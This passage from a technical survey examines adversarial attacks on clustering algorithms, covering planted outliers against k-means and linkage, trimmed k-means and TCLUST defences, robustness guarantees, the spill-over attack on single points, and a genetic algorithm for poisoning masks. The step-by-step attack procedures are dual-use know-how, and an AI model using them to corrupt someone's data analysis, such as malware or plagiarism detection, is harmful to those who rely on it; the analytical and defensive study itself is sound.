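| 30 | 29% | 69% |
| 100 | 29% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 99.97% |

Jana, Fan and Kulkarni (2024), in *A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models*, likewise describe k-means++ as highly sensitive to outliers. They also show that Lloyd's algorithm can fail without an attacker. They construct two-cluster data with noise so heavy-tailed that extreme values are common, and show that one natural outlier can make the algorithm mislabel at least three eighths of the points.

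### Larger clusters need a larger attack

Suppose A and B each contain p tightly packed points and their centres are g apart. The attacker plants q identical points at distance D from the nearer centre. By the formula for Ward's merging cost, leaving the planted points in that cluster adds pq/(p + q) · D² to the total, while giving them their own centre and merging A with B adds p·g²/2. Merging is cheaper when

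q > p / (2(D/g)² − 1)

The table applies this to clusters of 1,000 points. It also covers k-medians, which sums distances instead of squared distances. In k-medians, merging adds p·g to the sum and keeping a smaller planted group adds q·D, so the attacker needs q > p·g/D.

| Distance of the planted group | Points needed against k-means | Points needed against k-medians |
|---|---|---|
| 2g | 143 | 501 |
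| 5g | 21 | 201 |
| 10g | 6 | 101 |
| 25g | 1 | 41 |

A bridge against single linkage doesn't have to get longer as the clusters gain points, but an attack on k-means then needs either more planted points or more distant ones. This supports the 2013 conjecture, at least if the attacker can't choose extreme values. Biggio and colleagues' own model keeps attack points inside a box around the data. But if the defender asks for many clusters, two of them may lie close together in a wide box. A group of points planted in an empty corner can then cause k-means to merge those two clusters, even though the group is far from both.

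A planted group can also split a cluster. Let A = {0, 1, 2} as before, but let B = {10, 14, 18}, which is more spread out. If the attacker adds two points at 24, keeping B whole gives a total squared distance to the cluster means of 154. Grouping {0, 1, 2, 10} and {14, 18, 24, 24} reduces it to 134.75, so the point at 10 moves from B to A. The planted points are only 6 from B's nearest point, and B's own points are 4 apart.

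### Breakdown and dissolution

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far from its clean value. *Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018) gives a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1) for the ordinary mean of n points, for k-means, and for a wider family of related methods, so a single added point is enough however large the dataset is.

With only one centre, replacing the mean by the median solves the problem, because the median stays near the real data as long as fewer than half the points are bad. Garcia-Escudero and Gordaliza (1999), in *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means*, were surprised to find that gentler penalties for distance don't protect k-means in the same way. In the six-point example, k-medians still merges A and B once z passes 37, compared with 25.1 for k-means. Merging two clusters adds a fixed amount to the objective,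 while keeping a distant point in a real cluster adds an amount that keeps rising with its distance, even if slowly.

*Robustness and Outliers*, by García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, reports the same weakness in partitioning around medoids, a related method whose centres must be data points. This method withstands a moderately distant outlier more often than k-means does, but it fails if the outlier is very remote or if there are slightly more outliers.

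The breakdown point measures damage to the centres, which can happen without damage to the clusters. If the defender in the example asks for three clusters, z gets the third centre and A and B stay intact. The attacker can still move that centre arbitrarily far, so by the usual definition the method has broken down.

In *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, Hennig (2008) therefore judges each original cluster separately, comparing it with the most similar cluster in the grouping produced after points are added. The dissolution point adapts the idea of breakdown to this comparison. It is the smallest amount of added data that can leave no cluster similar enough to the original. With two clusters and a distant z, the closest match for A is the cluster of all six real points, only half of which belong to A. A separate criterion, isolation robustness, concerns whether a given number of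 added points can merge clusters that are arbitrarily far apart. Under k-means with a fixed number of clusters, one point can do this if the attacker may place it anywhere.

Asking for more clusters may not solve the problem. García-Escudero and colleagues argue that users may know the right number of clusters beforehand and be unaware of the outliers, and that scattered outliers would require a very large number of extra clusters. An attacker who expects one spare cluster can also add another distant point.

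### What happens when the attacker's points must stay nearby?

Ackerman and colleagues, whose theorem about k − 1 points defeating linkage methods appeared earlier, also proved a positive result for k-means. They assume that no two points, including the attacker's, are more than 1 apart. The clean data form k clusters that are at most s wide, and every gap between clusters is more than r times the width of any cluster. If the largest cluster holds a share β of the |Y| clean points, then adding |O| points changes at most this share of the clean pairs:

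(8/r²) · (1 + 4|O| / (|Y|s²)) + 2kβ²

The first term shrinks as the clusters become better separated and as the attack gets smaller. The theorem applies to attack points between the clusters as well as outside them.

However, the last term doesn't shrink with better separation or a smaller attack. With clusters of equal size, it is 2/k. For two clusters this is 100%, so the bound gives no information. For ten clusters it is 20%, about the share of pairs that would change if five of the ten merged into one. So a result can count as robust here even if several clusters have merged.

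Suppose ten equal clusters are 0.05 wide and at least 0.5 apart. If the attacker adds 0.1% to the data, the bound is about 41% of pairs, and at 1% it exceeds 100%. The formula for planted groups suggests that k-means does better than the bound. If the centres are 0.55 apart and the planted group is at the maximum distance of 1, the attacker must add points equal to about 1.8% of the clean data to merge two of these clusters.

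These results apply to the best k-means solution. Ackerman and colleagues prove a similar bound for Lloyd's search with random starting points, provided the defender runs it enough times to be nearly sure that at least one run starts with a point from every cluster. With equal clusters and a 95% guarantee, their formula requires about 74 runs for three clusters and about 81,000 for ten.

Lloyd's search loses this protection if its first starting centre is the point farthest from the origin and each later one is the point farthest from the centres already chosen. This method always selects distant outliers, and Ackerman and colleagues prove that it makes Lloyd's search as vulnerable to k − 1 points as the linkage methods are. They don't analyse k-means++, but it is more likely to choose distant points as starting centres, which gives it much the same weakness in the six-point example.

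*Clustering in the Presence of Background Noise* (2014) interprets this work as a trade-off: no algorithm can both withstand added noise and respond fully to cluster structure. A method that always reports a well-separated group, however small, will also report one that an attacker plants. In bounded data, k-means can ignore a few planted points because it can also ignore a small real cluster.

### Trimmed k-means

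Trimming leaves a fixed share of the worst-fitting points out of the clustering. Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán introduced trimmed k-means in 1997, and García-Escudero, Gordaliza and Matrán (1999), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Multivariate Generalized Trimmed k-Means*, describe it as k-means on the observations that remain after the removal. The user chooses a share α, and the method looks for the set T of αn points to leave out and the k centres that together minimise

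Σ min_c ‖x − c‖², summed over the points x not in T

Nobody has to say in advance which points are suspicious or in which direction outliers lie. García-Escudero and colleagues describe a search that extends Lloyd's:

1. Pick k starting centres at random.
2. Keep the (1 − α)n points that lie closest to a centre and set the others aside.
3. Assign each kept point to its nearest centre, then move each centre to the mean of its points.
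4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.
5. Start again from other random centres, and in the end keep the cheapest result.

A point set aside in one round can return in the next. In the six-point example with z = 1,000, trimming one of the seven points repairs the clustering. Leaving out z gives the clean clusters, with a sum of squared distances to the cluster centers of 4. The best alternative keeps z in its own cluster and leaves out 0 or 12, which gives a sum of 110.8.

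The choice of starting centres still matters. If z is one of them, its distance to a centre is zero, so step 2 keeps it and discards a real point. The search then stops at an objective value of 110.8 and never removes z. Every start from two real points reaches the clean clusters, so a few repetitions are enough with uniformly random starts. But k-means++, the standard seeding method, would pick z in 99.97% of runs, so repeating the search would hardly help, and a defender who uses it could lose most of the benefit of trimming.

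Trimming one point fails when the attacker inserts two distant ones. If they are at 100 and 200, the method trims one and gives the other its own centre, so A and B merge again, with a k-means objective of 154. If both are at 100, the method keeps both and trims a real point, which lowers the objective to 110.8. Placing the inserted points together therefore makes them less likely to be trimmed.

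Trimming can also remove points from the gaps between clusters. In a two-dimensional example from García-Escudero and colleagues, trimming 10% of the data recovers three main groups that have bridge points between them. Standard outlier tests miss such points because no single coordinate is extreme.

Chawla and Gionis (2013) proposed nearly the same procedure for computer scientists under the name k-means−−. The user gives the number of outliers instead of a share, and the algorithm returns the outliers along with the clusters. It is vulnerable to the same problems, a bad start and a planted group larger than the chosen number of outliers.

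### TCLUST and the shape of clusters

Trimmed k-means works best for round clusters of similar size and spread. It may cut a long cluster into pieces or join two long clusters that lie side by side. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues (2008), in *A general trimming approach to robust cluster Analysis*, therefore developed TCLUST, which fits a normal distribution to each cluster. It trims a share α of the points and maximises

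Σ log( p_j · φ(x; m_j, S_j) ), summed over the kept points x of every cluster j

where φ is the normal density, p_j is the cluster's weight, m_j its centre, and S_j its scatter matrix, which describes how far and in which directions the cluster spreads.

Without a further rule, this problem has no solution, because a cluster consisting of a single point can have an ever smaller scatter, which makes the density at that point, and so the score, grow without limit. TCLUST therefore requires the largest eigenvalue of the scatter matrices, across all clusters, to be at most c times the smallest. These eigenvalues are the variances along each cluster's main directions. With c = 1, all clusters are round and equally spread, and TCLUST becomes a weighted version of trimmed k-means. With c = 50, one cluster may be about seven times as wide as another.

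A large c makes TCLUST easier to attack. In d dimensions, if one cluster's variances are all c times smaller than another's, each of its points scores (d/2) · log c higher, or about 19.6 with 10 features and c = 50. An attacker can exploit this by planting nearly identical points, which TCLUST is then more likely to keep while trimming real ones. A small c reduces this advantage but also prevents TCLUST from fitting real clusters that differ in shape.

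According to *Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions* (2026), TCLUST with one cluster and a large c is equivalent to a robust estimator called the minimum covariance determinant, which looks for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This subset is the most compact majority of the data. With several clusters, an attacker can sometimes succeed by inserting points that displace the weakest cluster, without outnumbering that majority.

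### How much should the defender trim?

Trimming too few points leaves distant ones that take up centres, while trimming too many may remove a small real cluster. An attack increases the second risk. Suppose we add a small real cluster C = {30, 31} to A and B, and the defender asks for three clusters and trims two points. On clean data, the method trims one edge point each from A and B and keeps C. Now the attacker adds two points at 100. Trimming both would leave the three real clusters, with a total squared error of 4.5. Trimming C instead gives an error of only 4, because the planted points are identical and add no error. The best solution keeps the fake cluster and discards the real one, even though the defender allowed for exactly the right number of outliers.

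*Robust Bregman Clustering* describes the same exchange for a planted cluster that is larger than the smallest real one. Its guarantee for trimmed methods therefore depends on both the share trimmed and the weight of the smallest cluster. The breakdown point is roughly the trimmed share when there is one centre, but it can be much lower when there are several centres and one cluster is small.

A small group of similar points may be either an attack or a real discovery, so the problem isn't purely technical. *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis* notes that it isn't obvious whether a small, tight group of outliers should count as a proper cluster. *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering* (2023) finds a similar ambiguity between outliers and clusters that are very small or very spread out. In malware collections, a new family may begin with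 only a few samples, so heavy trimming could discard what analysts most want to find.

The number of clusters and the trimming share also depend on each other, since a planted group can either be trimmed or get an extra centre. *Regularized trimmed Factorial and Reduced K-means for contaminated high-dimensional data* (2026) reports that recent work chooses the two together. Riani and co-authors propose avoiding this joint choice by searching for one cluster at a time and trimming more than half the data in each search. The breakdown point can then be arbitrarily high, but rescaling or rotating the features may change the results.

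### Guarantees against deliberate outliers

Whether a guarantee covers an attacker depends on its assumptions about where outliers come from. In Huber's classic model, outliers are random draws from an unknown distribution. In the adversarial model that *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) uses, an attacker sees the clean sample, then replaces a chosen share of it with arbitrary values. *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* (2026) gives bounds for corrupted data but assumes that the outliers are independent of the real points, so its bounds don't cover an attacker who studies the data before choosing where to plant points.

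Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering*, prove a guarantee that holds wherever the outliers lie. Their method measures the distance from each point to its 2ℓ-th nearest neighbour, where ℓ is the number of outliers the defender expects. It removes the ℓ points with the largest distances and runs ordinary k-means on the rest. If every cluster in the best solution has at least 3ℓ points, the lowest possible k-means objective on the remaining data is at most 9 times the lowest possible after removing the best set of ℓ points. A variant that sums the distances to several neighbours lowers the factor to 5.98.

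Planting points close together doesn't defeat the method because it uses 2ℓ neighbours. With a small fixed number of neighbours, such as five, a tight group of six planted points would look like a normal dense region. Among 2ℓ neighbours, at least ℓ must be real, so a planted group far from the data always gets a large distance. Jiang and Zhou also found in experiments that a small fixed number can give noticeably worse clusterings on some datasets.

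A bound on cost does not directly determine which points are grouped together, but cost and grouping are closely linked when clusters are far apart. In the six-point example with z = 1,000, the clean clusters cost 4 and every other result costs more than 60. A bound of 9 · 4 = 36 therefore leaves only the clean clusters, if the defender then solves k-means exactly. When clusters nearly touch, a clustering could satisfy the same bound and still misplace many points.

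This guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about cluster sizes. Jiang and Zhou show that any minimum size above ℓ gives a constant approximation factor, which gets worse as the minimum approaches ℓ. Without such an assumption, the best known factor for a polynomial-time algorithm that uses exactly k centres and ℓ removals is about 53, and the algorithms that achieve it are too slow for large datasets. Jiang and Zhou's method handled up to 5 million points, and its k-means objective values often matched or beat those of more complicated methods.

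Jana and colleagues instead bound the share of mislabelled points. In their model, each real point is its cluster's centre plus random noise, and the chance that the noise's length exceeds x is at most G(x/σ) for some decreasing function G. An attacker sees all the data and can add points anywhere. Their algorithm assigns points to the nearest centre, as Lloyd's does, but updates the centres differently. In each cluster, it finds the smallest ball that is centred on a data point and contains a fixed share of the cluster, always more than half, then moves the cluster's centre to the mean of the points in that ball.

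With a share of three quarters, this keeps 10, 11 and 12 from the cluster {10, 11, 12, z}, so the centre stays at 11 however far away z is. If the attacker instead adds four identical points to the three real ones and the share is just over half, the tightest ball holds the four planted points out of seven, and the centre moves to them.

The guarantee has the same limit. Let w be the smallest cluster's share of the n clean points and Δ the smallest distance between two true centres. The attacker may add nw(1 − ψ) points, where ψ is between 0 and 1, which is always fewer than the smallest cluster contains. If the clusters are far enough apart and the starting centres are good enough, then from the second round on the expected share of mislabelled real points is at most

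k² · G(Δ/2σ − h) + 8k · e^(−nw/4)

The required distance between clusters depends on the attack through h, which grows as ψ approaches 0. For noise with Gaussian tails, h grows roughly like 1/√ψ. If the noise has only a few finite moments, h grows exponentially in 1/ψ, so the clusters must be very far apart to withstand a large attack. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so a defender can't use it to calculate a safe distance for a particular dataset.

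When h is small and there are few clusters and features, the error rate is close to the best any method can achieve. It is about exp(−Δ²/8σ²) for Gaussian noise and about (2σ/Δ)^p for noise with p finite moments. With Δ = 8σ, these are 0.03% and, for p = 2, about 6%, before constant factors.

*Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* (2023) reached the optimal rate for Gaussian-like noise with a simpler update, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. Jana and colleagues expect that approach to need clusters about √d times farther apart in d dimensions, because outliers can shift the median in every coordinate at once.

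Both approaches need good starting centres, and plain trimming can fail without them. Jana and colleagues find these centres by looking for points with dense neighbourhoods, but this method tolerates far fewer outliers than the later steps. With two equal clusters, it is proven to work when attack points make up at most about 0.8% of the data. With ten equal clusters, the limit is one attack point in 64,000. Jana and colleagues didn't try to optimise these limits, so the method may withstand more in practice. Its running time grows with the square of the number of points and exponentially with the number of clusters.

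Another approach splits the data into blocks, computes an average in each and takes the median of the results. *Convex Clustering Redefined* (2025) applies this to convex clustering, which starts with a separate centre for every point and gradually draws the centres together. It argues that outliers usually affect only some of the blocks, so they don't distort the median, even in adversarial settings. This protection depends on the number of blocks. If the defender assigns points at random to 100 blocks, about 70 distant points are enough to land in half of them, however large the dataset is. In the experiments, the method also failed to detect some outliers deep inside the clusters.

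Jana and colleagues point out that an attacker who adds more points than the smallest cluster contains can replace it with a cluster of their own and mislead any reasonable algorithm, so no improvement in these methods can remove that limit. An attacker with fewer points can still avoid trimming by altering real data so slightly that no point looks like an outlier.

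## Can the altered point pass for ordinary data?

*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) presents an attack that alters a single existing data point so that other points change cluster, without making the altered point look like an outlier. The other points that change cluster are called spill-over points.

One example is the plagiarism detector AnDarwin. Developers can edit only their own apps, but one edit might put several other apps in the wrong cluster.

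### Choosing a point and moving it

The attack deals with two clusters at a time. Call them K1, which is to lose points, and K2, which is to gain them. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the mean c₂ of K2.
2. Pick the point x of K1 that lies closest to c₂.
3. Choose a change ε that alters each feature j by at most Δ_j, and replace x with x + ε.
4. Run the defender's clustering on the altered dataset and compute the clustering distance d_c between the old and new groupings.
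5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other changes and keep the one that gives the largest d_c.

Chhabra and colleagues pick x this way because they take it to be the point of K1 nearest the boundary between the clusters, which is often but not always true. If the k-means centres are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the boundary is the vertical line through (5, 0). The point (4, 0) is closer to c₂ than (4.9, 6) is, but it is 1 unit from the boundary, while (4.9, 6) is only 0.1 units away.

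If s of the n points switch from K1 to K2, s(n − s) pairs change, so d_c grows with every switch until half the dataset has moved. The direction of the switch doesn't affect d_c, so the search could equally end with points from K2 in K1.

The score jumps when a point switches clusters and is flat everywhere else, so the attacker can't follow a gradient. Chhabra and colleagues instead use a derivative-free search. It tries an initial set of changes spread over the permitted range, fits a smooth surface to their scores, and uses the surface to choose which change to try next. They report that this method gives much better results than genetic algorithms or simulated annealing and depends less on its settings.

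### Which points count as outliers?

The limits Δ_j are there to keep the altered point from standing out. To set them, Chhabra and colleagues start from a standard measure called Mahalanobis depth:

D(x) = 1 / (1 + (x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x̄ is the mean of the data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With one feature, the depth is 1/(1 + z²), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The depth is 1 at the mean, 0.5 at one standard deviation and 0.1 at three, so a low depth indicates an outlier.

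Depth is misleading when computed over a whole dataset with two clusters, because the overall mean lies in the gap between them. Chhabra and colleagues write that points in the gap have very small depth, but their formula gives these points a large depth, so a point in the empty middle looks like the most ordinary one. They therefore compute the depth separately for each cluster and add the results. For clusters centred at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, a point at 5 gets a summed depth of 0.08, while a point at either centre gets 1.01.

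Images cause another difficulty because, with 784 pixels and about 200 images per cluster, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Chhabra and colleagues instead compute the summed depth for each feature separately and take the lowest value, which they call Coordinate-wise Min-Mahalanobis-Depth (COMD). They then choose the limits so that the altered point's COMD is above the dataset's 0.1 quantile, which means that at least about a tenth of the data looks as unusual or more so.

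They describe COMD as a conservative measure, but it can miss obvious outliers because it ignores how features vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.95 within a cluster, and a point lies one standard deviation above the mean in one feature and one below it in the other. Each feature alone gives a depth of 0.5. The full Mahalanobis depth is 1/41, or about 0.02, because features this strongly correlated almost never lie that far on opposite sides of their means.

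COMD also becomes a weaker test as features are added, because an ordinary image is often extreme in at least one pixel. In one of the MNIST attacks, the altered image had a COMD of 0.067, which means that some pixel was at least 3.7 standard deviations from the mean of both clusters. About half of the images still scored no better. An attacker can also change hundreds of other pixels without lowering the score, as long as none of them becomes the most extreme. In the original attack that turns 3s into 2s, the altered image had a higher COMD than 83% of the dataset. When Cinà and colleagues reran that attack, it altered 413 of the 784 pixels.

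A much simpler check, for pixel values above the permitted maximum, would have caught some of the altered images. Cinà and colleagues found such values, and bringing them back into range reduced the number of misclustered digits from 24 to 21 in one test and from 11 to 9 in another.

### Why another point can switch under k-means

Chhabra and colleagues prove their Theorem 1, which concerns k-means with two clusters, using a simple version of the attack. Let the clusters K1 and K2 have centres c₁ and c₂, and let K1 have n₁ points. Take a point x of K1 on the side facing K2, so that ⟨x − c₁, c₂ − c₁⟩ ≥ 0. The attacker moves x onto c₂, where its depth within K2 is as high as possible.

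The centre of K2 stays where it is, because the new point sits right on it. But K1 has lost x, so its centre moves away from K2:

c₁′ = (n₁c₁ − x) / (n₁ − 1), which gives c₁ − c₁′ = (x − c₁) / (n₁ − 1)

Now take another point y of K1 with ⟨x − c₁, y − c₁⟩ ≥ 0, meaning that it lies in roughly the same direction from c₁ as x did. Let α = ‖y − c₂‖² − ‖y − c₁‖² be the margin by which y belonged to K1. Expanding ‖y − c₁′‖² shows that y is now closer to c₂ than to c₁′ if

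α < ‖c₁ − c₁′‖² + 2⟨y − c₁, c₁ − c₁′⟩

If so, leaving y in K1 contradicts the rule that every point belongs to its nearest centre, and the old grouping can't survive.

Spill-over depends on whether the dataset contains a point with such a small margin. Under the theorem, a spill-over point "may exist" but isn't guaranteed. In the earlier six-point example, with clusters {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, moving the point at 2 to 11 shifts the boundary from 6 to 5.75. The nearest remaining points are at 1 and 10, so no other point changes cluster.

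### How far does the boundary move?

The right-hand side of the condition shrinks as K1 gains points. Suppose K1 has 51 points with their centre at 0, and the centre of K2 is at 10. Moving a point from 4 to 10 shifts K1's centre to −4/50 = −0.08 and the boundary from 5 to 4.96, so only points between 4.96 and 5 switch clusters. If K1's points are spread evenly from −5 to 5, that strip contains about 0.2 points on average. A larger dataset doesn't help the attacker, because doubling the number of points halves the strip's width as it doubles the density.

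The search can find a somewhat better alteration than the one in the proof. If K2 has 50 points, moving x only as far as 5.1 pulls K2's centre back to 9.90 and the boundary to 4.91. This shifts the boundary about twice as far as the proof's alteration does while moving x much less, but it leaves x in a sparser region if there is a gap between the clusters.

Spill-over can also cause more spill-over. After the move from 4 to 10, a point at 4.97 would join K2, shifting both centres and moving the boundary from 4.96 to 4.86. This shift is larger than the one the attacker caused directly, and any points between 4.86 and 4.96 would then join K2 too. One alteration may therefore reassign several points if the boundary runs through a crowded region, but it causes no spill-over in an empty one.

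Statistical theory also suggests that one point should matter little in a large dataset. Rakhlin and Caponnetto, in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, compare the best k-means solutions for two random samples of n points from the same bounded distribution. If the samples differ in far fewer than √n points, the solutions become arbitrarily close as n grows, even if several solutions are equally good for the distribution as a whole. When several are equally good, changing about √n points can be enough to switch the result from one to another. The theorem assumes random samples and gives no bound for a particular n, so it doesn't directly limit what an attacker can do to a dataset of 140 wheat kernels. Meilă (2019) shows that if a finite dataset has a sufficiently good k-means clustering, every other good one is close to it.

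### Results on digits, wheat and hand postures

Chhabra and colleagues first tried the attack on artificial data with two features. The clusters had centres at (1, 0) and (5, 0) and standard deviations of 1.45 and 0.75. Altering one point moved it and one other point to the other cluster.

They then attacked Ward linkage on two sets of handwritten digits and k-means on two smaller collections of measurements. The UCI digit images are only 8 × 8 pixels, much smaller than those in MNIST. The wheat data describe each kernel by seven features, such as its area and the length of its groove. The posture data have nine features, which are the coordinates of three markers on a glove.

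| Algorithm and data | K1 (size) | K2 (size) | Misclustered | COMD of the altered point | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, UCI digits | 4 (181) | 1 (182) | 24 | 0.061 | 0.10 |
| Ward, UCI digits | 9 (164) | 8 (190) | 21 | 0.114 | 0.285 |
| Ward, MNIST | 4 (192) | 1 (208) | 11 | 0.067 | 0.49 |
| Ward, MNIST | 3 (176) | 2 (224) | 2 | 0.13 | 0.828 |
| k-means, wheat seeds | Rosa (79) | Kama (61) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
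| k-means, hand postures | Grab (209) | Point1 (191) | 5 | 0.325 | 0.27 |

The counts for k-means include the altered point, so only one other wheat kernel and four other postures changed clusters. The pictures of misclustered digits also include the altered image, so the counts for Ward probably include it as well. Even so, changing one UCI digit moved about 13% of the points in K1 in both tests.

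The results for these six pairs of clusters were not repeated on other samples, so it is unclear how typical they are. The k-means counts are also small enough to need a control, because a few borderline points might switch clusters without any attack if Lloyd's search starts from different centres.

The clusters weren't far apart before the attack. The wheat data have 70 kernels of each variety, but the clean clusters have 79 and 61, so at least nine Kama kernels were already in the Rosa cluster. The boundary evidently ran through a region where the varieties overlap, which is where spill-over is most likely.

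The digit attacks worked directly on pixels. By 2022, deep clustering, which uses neural networks, had become the leading approach for image datasets. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) studied attacks on these models.

### Why Ward linkage can move a whole group

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to Ward linkage, and Chhabra and colleagues left a theory of that case for later. The way Ward linkage builds its clusters likely explains the larger numbers. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, describe its sequence of merges as a heuristic, used because finding the best partition would take too long. The algorithm never undoes a merge, so once a group has formed, its members all end up in the same final cluster.

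Suppose a dataset has a group P of 100 points at 0, a group R of 100 points at 20.2, and a group M between them with five points at 9 and five at 11. The defender wants two clusters. Ward linkage first joins the ten points of M, whose mean is 10. Joining M to P would then increase the within-cluster sum of squares by 909, and joining M to R would increase it by 946, so all of M goes to P.

The attacker now moves one point of M from 11 to 13. The mean of M rises to 10.2, which is exactly 10 from R, and this reverses the order of the two costs. All ten points of M are then grouped with R, including the nine that the attacker did not move.

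On the same data, the best k-means solution splits M, putting the 9s with P and the 11s with R. The attacker's change moves the boundary by about 0.01, and no point switches clusters. K-means can also change abruptly when two very different solutions have nearly the same objective value, but Ward linkage makes a long series of irreversible merges, and a near-tie at any of the later ones is enough to cause such a change.

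Such jumps can happen without an attacker. *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* randomly deleted between one point and 10% of the points in real datasets, and Ward's clusters changed more than single linkage's, even though single linkage is easy to attack with bridge points.

The comparison with k-means is less secure because Chhabra and colleagues didn't attack any dataset under both algorithms. Some of the difference between 24 digits and 5 postures may therefore come from the data. The MNIST attack on the 3s moved only two images under Ward linkage, probably because no large group was close to a tie.

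### What if the attacker has the wrong distance?

Chhabra and colleagues also claim that the attack can work when the attacker doesn't know exactly how the defender measures distance. In Theorem 2, the attacker's distance d′ differs from the defender's distance d by at most ζ for any pair of points. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, a point y that spills over when measured with d′ also spills over when measured with d.

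To establish this, a proof has to show that y is closer to the centre of K2 than to the centre of K1 under d, so that the difference between the two distances is negative. The published proof instead derives

d(y, c̄₂) − d(y, c̄₁) > −γ − 2ζ

where c̄₁ and c̄₂ are the defender's centres after the attack, and γ ≥ 0 adds up several distances between centres. The right-hand side is negative, but a number greater than −0.5, say, can be −0.3 or 3. The inequality allows y to spill over without showing that it does.

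Suppose that after the attack, y is closer to K2's centre than to K1's by a margin m under d′. By the triangle inequality, y is also closer to K2's centre under d if m is greater than 2ζ plus the distances between the attacker's centres and the defender's. To count as a spill-over point, y must also have belonged to K1 under d before the attack.

This requirement is strict for k-means. In the example where the boundary moves from 5 to 4.96, no spill-over point can have a margin above 0.08. Even if the attacker has the centres exactly right, ζ must then be below 0.04. The centres are about 10 apart, so the attacker needs to know distances to within 0.4% of the gap between them.

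The experiments don't settle whether the attacker needs to know the defender's distance measure. The attacker scores each change by running the defender's clustering, which applies the true measure whether or not the attacker knows it. Chhabra and colleagues report no test in which the attacker prepared a change with the wrong measure and then applied it to the real system.

### How black is the box?

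Chhabra and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the clustering algorithm. But in Biggio and colleagues' framework, the attacker has full knowledge of the data and features. Instead of knowing the algorithm and its settings, they can run the defender's clustering on the whole dataset as often as they like, changing one point each time, and see the cluster of every point.

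The label is accurate because the search doesn't use the algorithm's internals, but few real attackers would have the access it needs. Someone who uploads an app to a market doesn't learn how the plagiarism detector regrouped every other app, let alone after each of many small edits.

An attacker could instead run a private copy of the algorithm, but would need to know which implementation to copy, and the algorithm's name may not be enough to identify it. Murtagh and Legendre found that two standard functions in the statistics language R, both with a "Ward" option, gave different results for the same distances. One of them implements Ward's method only if it is given squared distances, and can otherwise produce a very different tree. Such a difference could easily spoil an attack whose outcome depends on a near-tie between merges.

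The attack is also limited to two clusters that a flat boundary can separate. The flat boundary is hardly a restriction for k-means, which always separates two clusters with one. The limit to two clusters matters more. Each experiment used data from only two groups and asked for two clusters. In a collection of all ten digits, an altered 4 might affect the 9s before it affected the 1s, and a change in one merge could alter which clusters remain at the cut. The attacker could still measure the result by rerunning the clustering, but neither the theorems nor the experiments cover more than two clusters.

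### Would trimming remove the altered point?

In the proof's version of the attack, the altered point sits exactly on c₂, so trimmed k-means would remove it last. If the attacker moves it to 5.1 instead, it is 4.8 from the nearest centre, and trimming may well remove it. But removing it doesn't restore the original point at 4, so K1 is still one point short, its centre stays at −0.08, and the boundary returns only to 4.96.

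Trimming can still limit the damage without identifying the altered point. The points most likely to switch clusters lie near the boundary, far from both centres. If each cluster is spread evenly over a distance of 5 on either side of its centre, trimming 10% of the data removes everything between about 4.5 and 5.5, including the points that would have switched. The defender loses about ten ordinary points, but the rest stay in the right clusters.

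With Ward linkage the outcome is much less predictable. Suppose the defender cleans P, M and R with trimmed k-means and then applies Ward linkage. The altered point at 13 is closer to a centre than any other member of M, so trimming removes the other members first. Trimming one point removes one of the 11s, and the rest of M still joins R. Trimming two brings the mean of M back down to 10, and M rejoins P even though the altered point is still in the data.

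A defender could also discard the 10% of the data with the lowest COMD values. The altered point would survive in five of the six experiments and be borderline in the sixth, because the attacker chose the change to pass this test.

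## Can an attacker find poisoning points by querying the algorithm?

The spill-over attack alters one point and reruns the defender's clustering to score each attempt. Cinà and colleagues use the same kind of access to alter many points at once. In each query, the attacker submits the whole dataset with some values changed and reads back the cluster of every point, which also reveals the number of clusters.

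### Why following a gradient doesn't work

Many attacks on neural networks compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input does the most harm. Clustering rarely has a useful gradient because, as with the spill-over attack, the score changes only when a point switches clusters. Suppose an attacker starts with the k-means clusters {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} and moves the point at 2 to the right. In the best solution, the point stays in its cluster until it reaches about 5.9, then switches. The clustering distance d_c is 0 up to that position and √10 just after it.

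Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, find the same pattern in convex clustering, which gives every point xᵢ its own centre yᵢ and minimises

½ Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σ w_ij ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

Two points share a cluster if their centres coincide. Any change to the data can shift the centres slightly, but the clusters change only when centres meet or separate. In Zheng and Li's tests, moderate noise did not change the clusters, and stronger noise changed them in steps.

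Cinà and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which needs only the scores and combines and randomly varies earlier attempts.

### The genetic attack

As mentioned earlier, the attacker may change values only in a chosen set T of samples, each by at most δ. With d features, that is at most |T| · d values. The changes form a table ε, called a mask, which is zero for every sample outside T. If X is the clean data and C the defender's algorithm, the search looks for the mask that minimises

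AMI(C(X), C(X + ε)) + λ · ‖ε‖₀ · ‖ε‖_∞

where ‖ε‖₀ is the number of altered values and ‖ε‖_∞ the largest change. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with one random mask and score it.
2. Pick an earlier mask, with a probability proportional to e^(−score). This is the choice step.
3. With probability 0.85, cross it with the newest mask, taking each value from the picked mask with probability 0.85 and otherwise from the newest one.
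4. Mutate the result: with probability 0.05, add a random amount between −δ and δ to a value, then cut it back to the limit. Also reset each value to zero with probability 0.001.
5. Score the new mask with one query, keep it, and return to step 2. At the end, use the best mask found.

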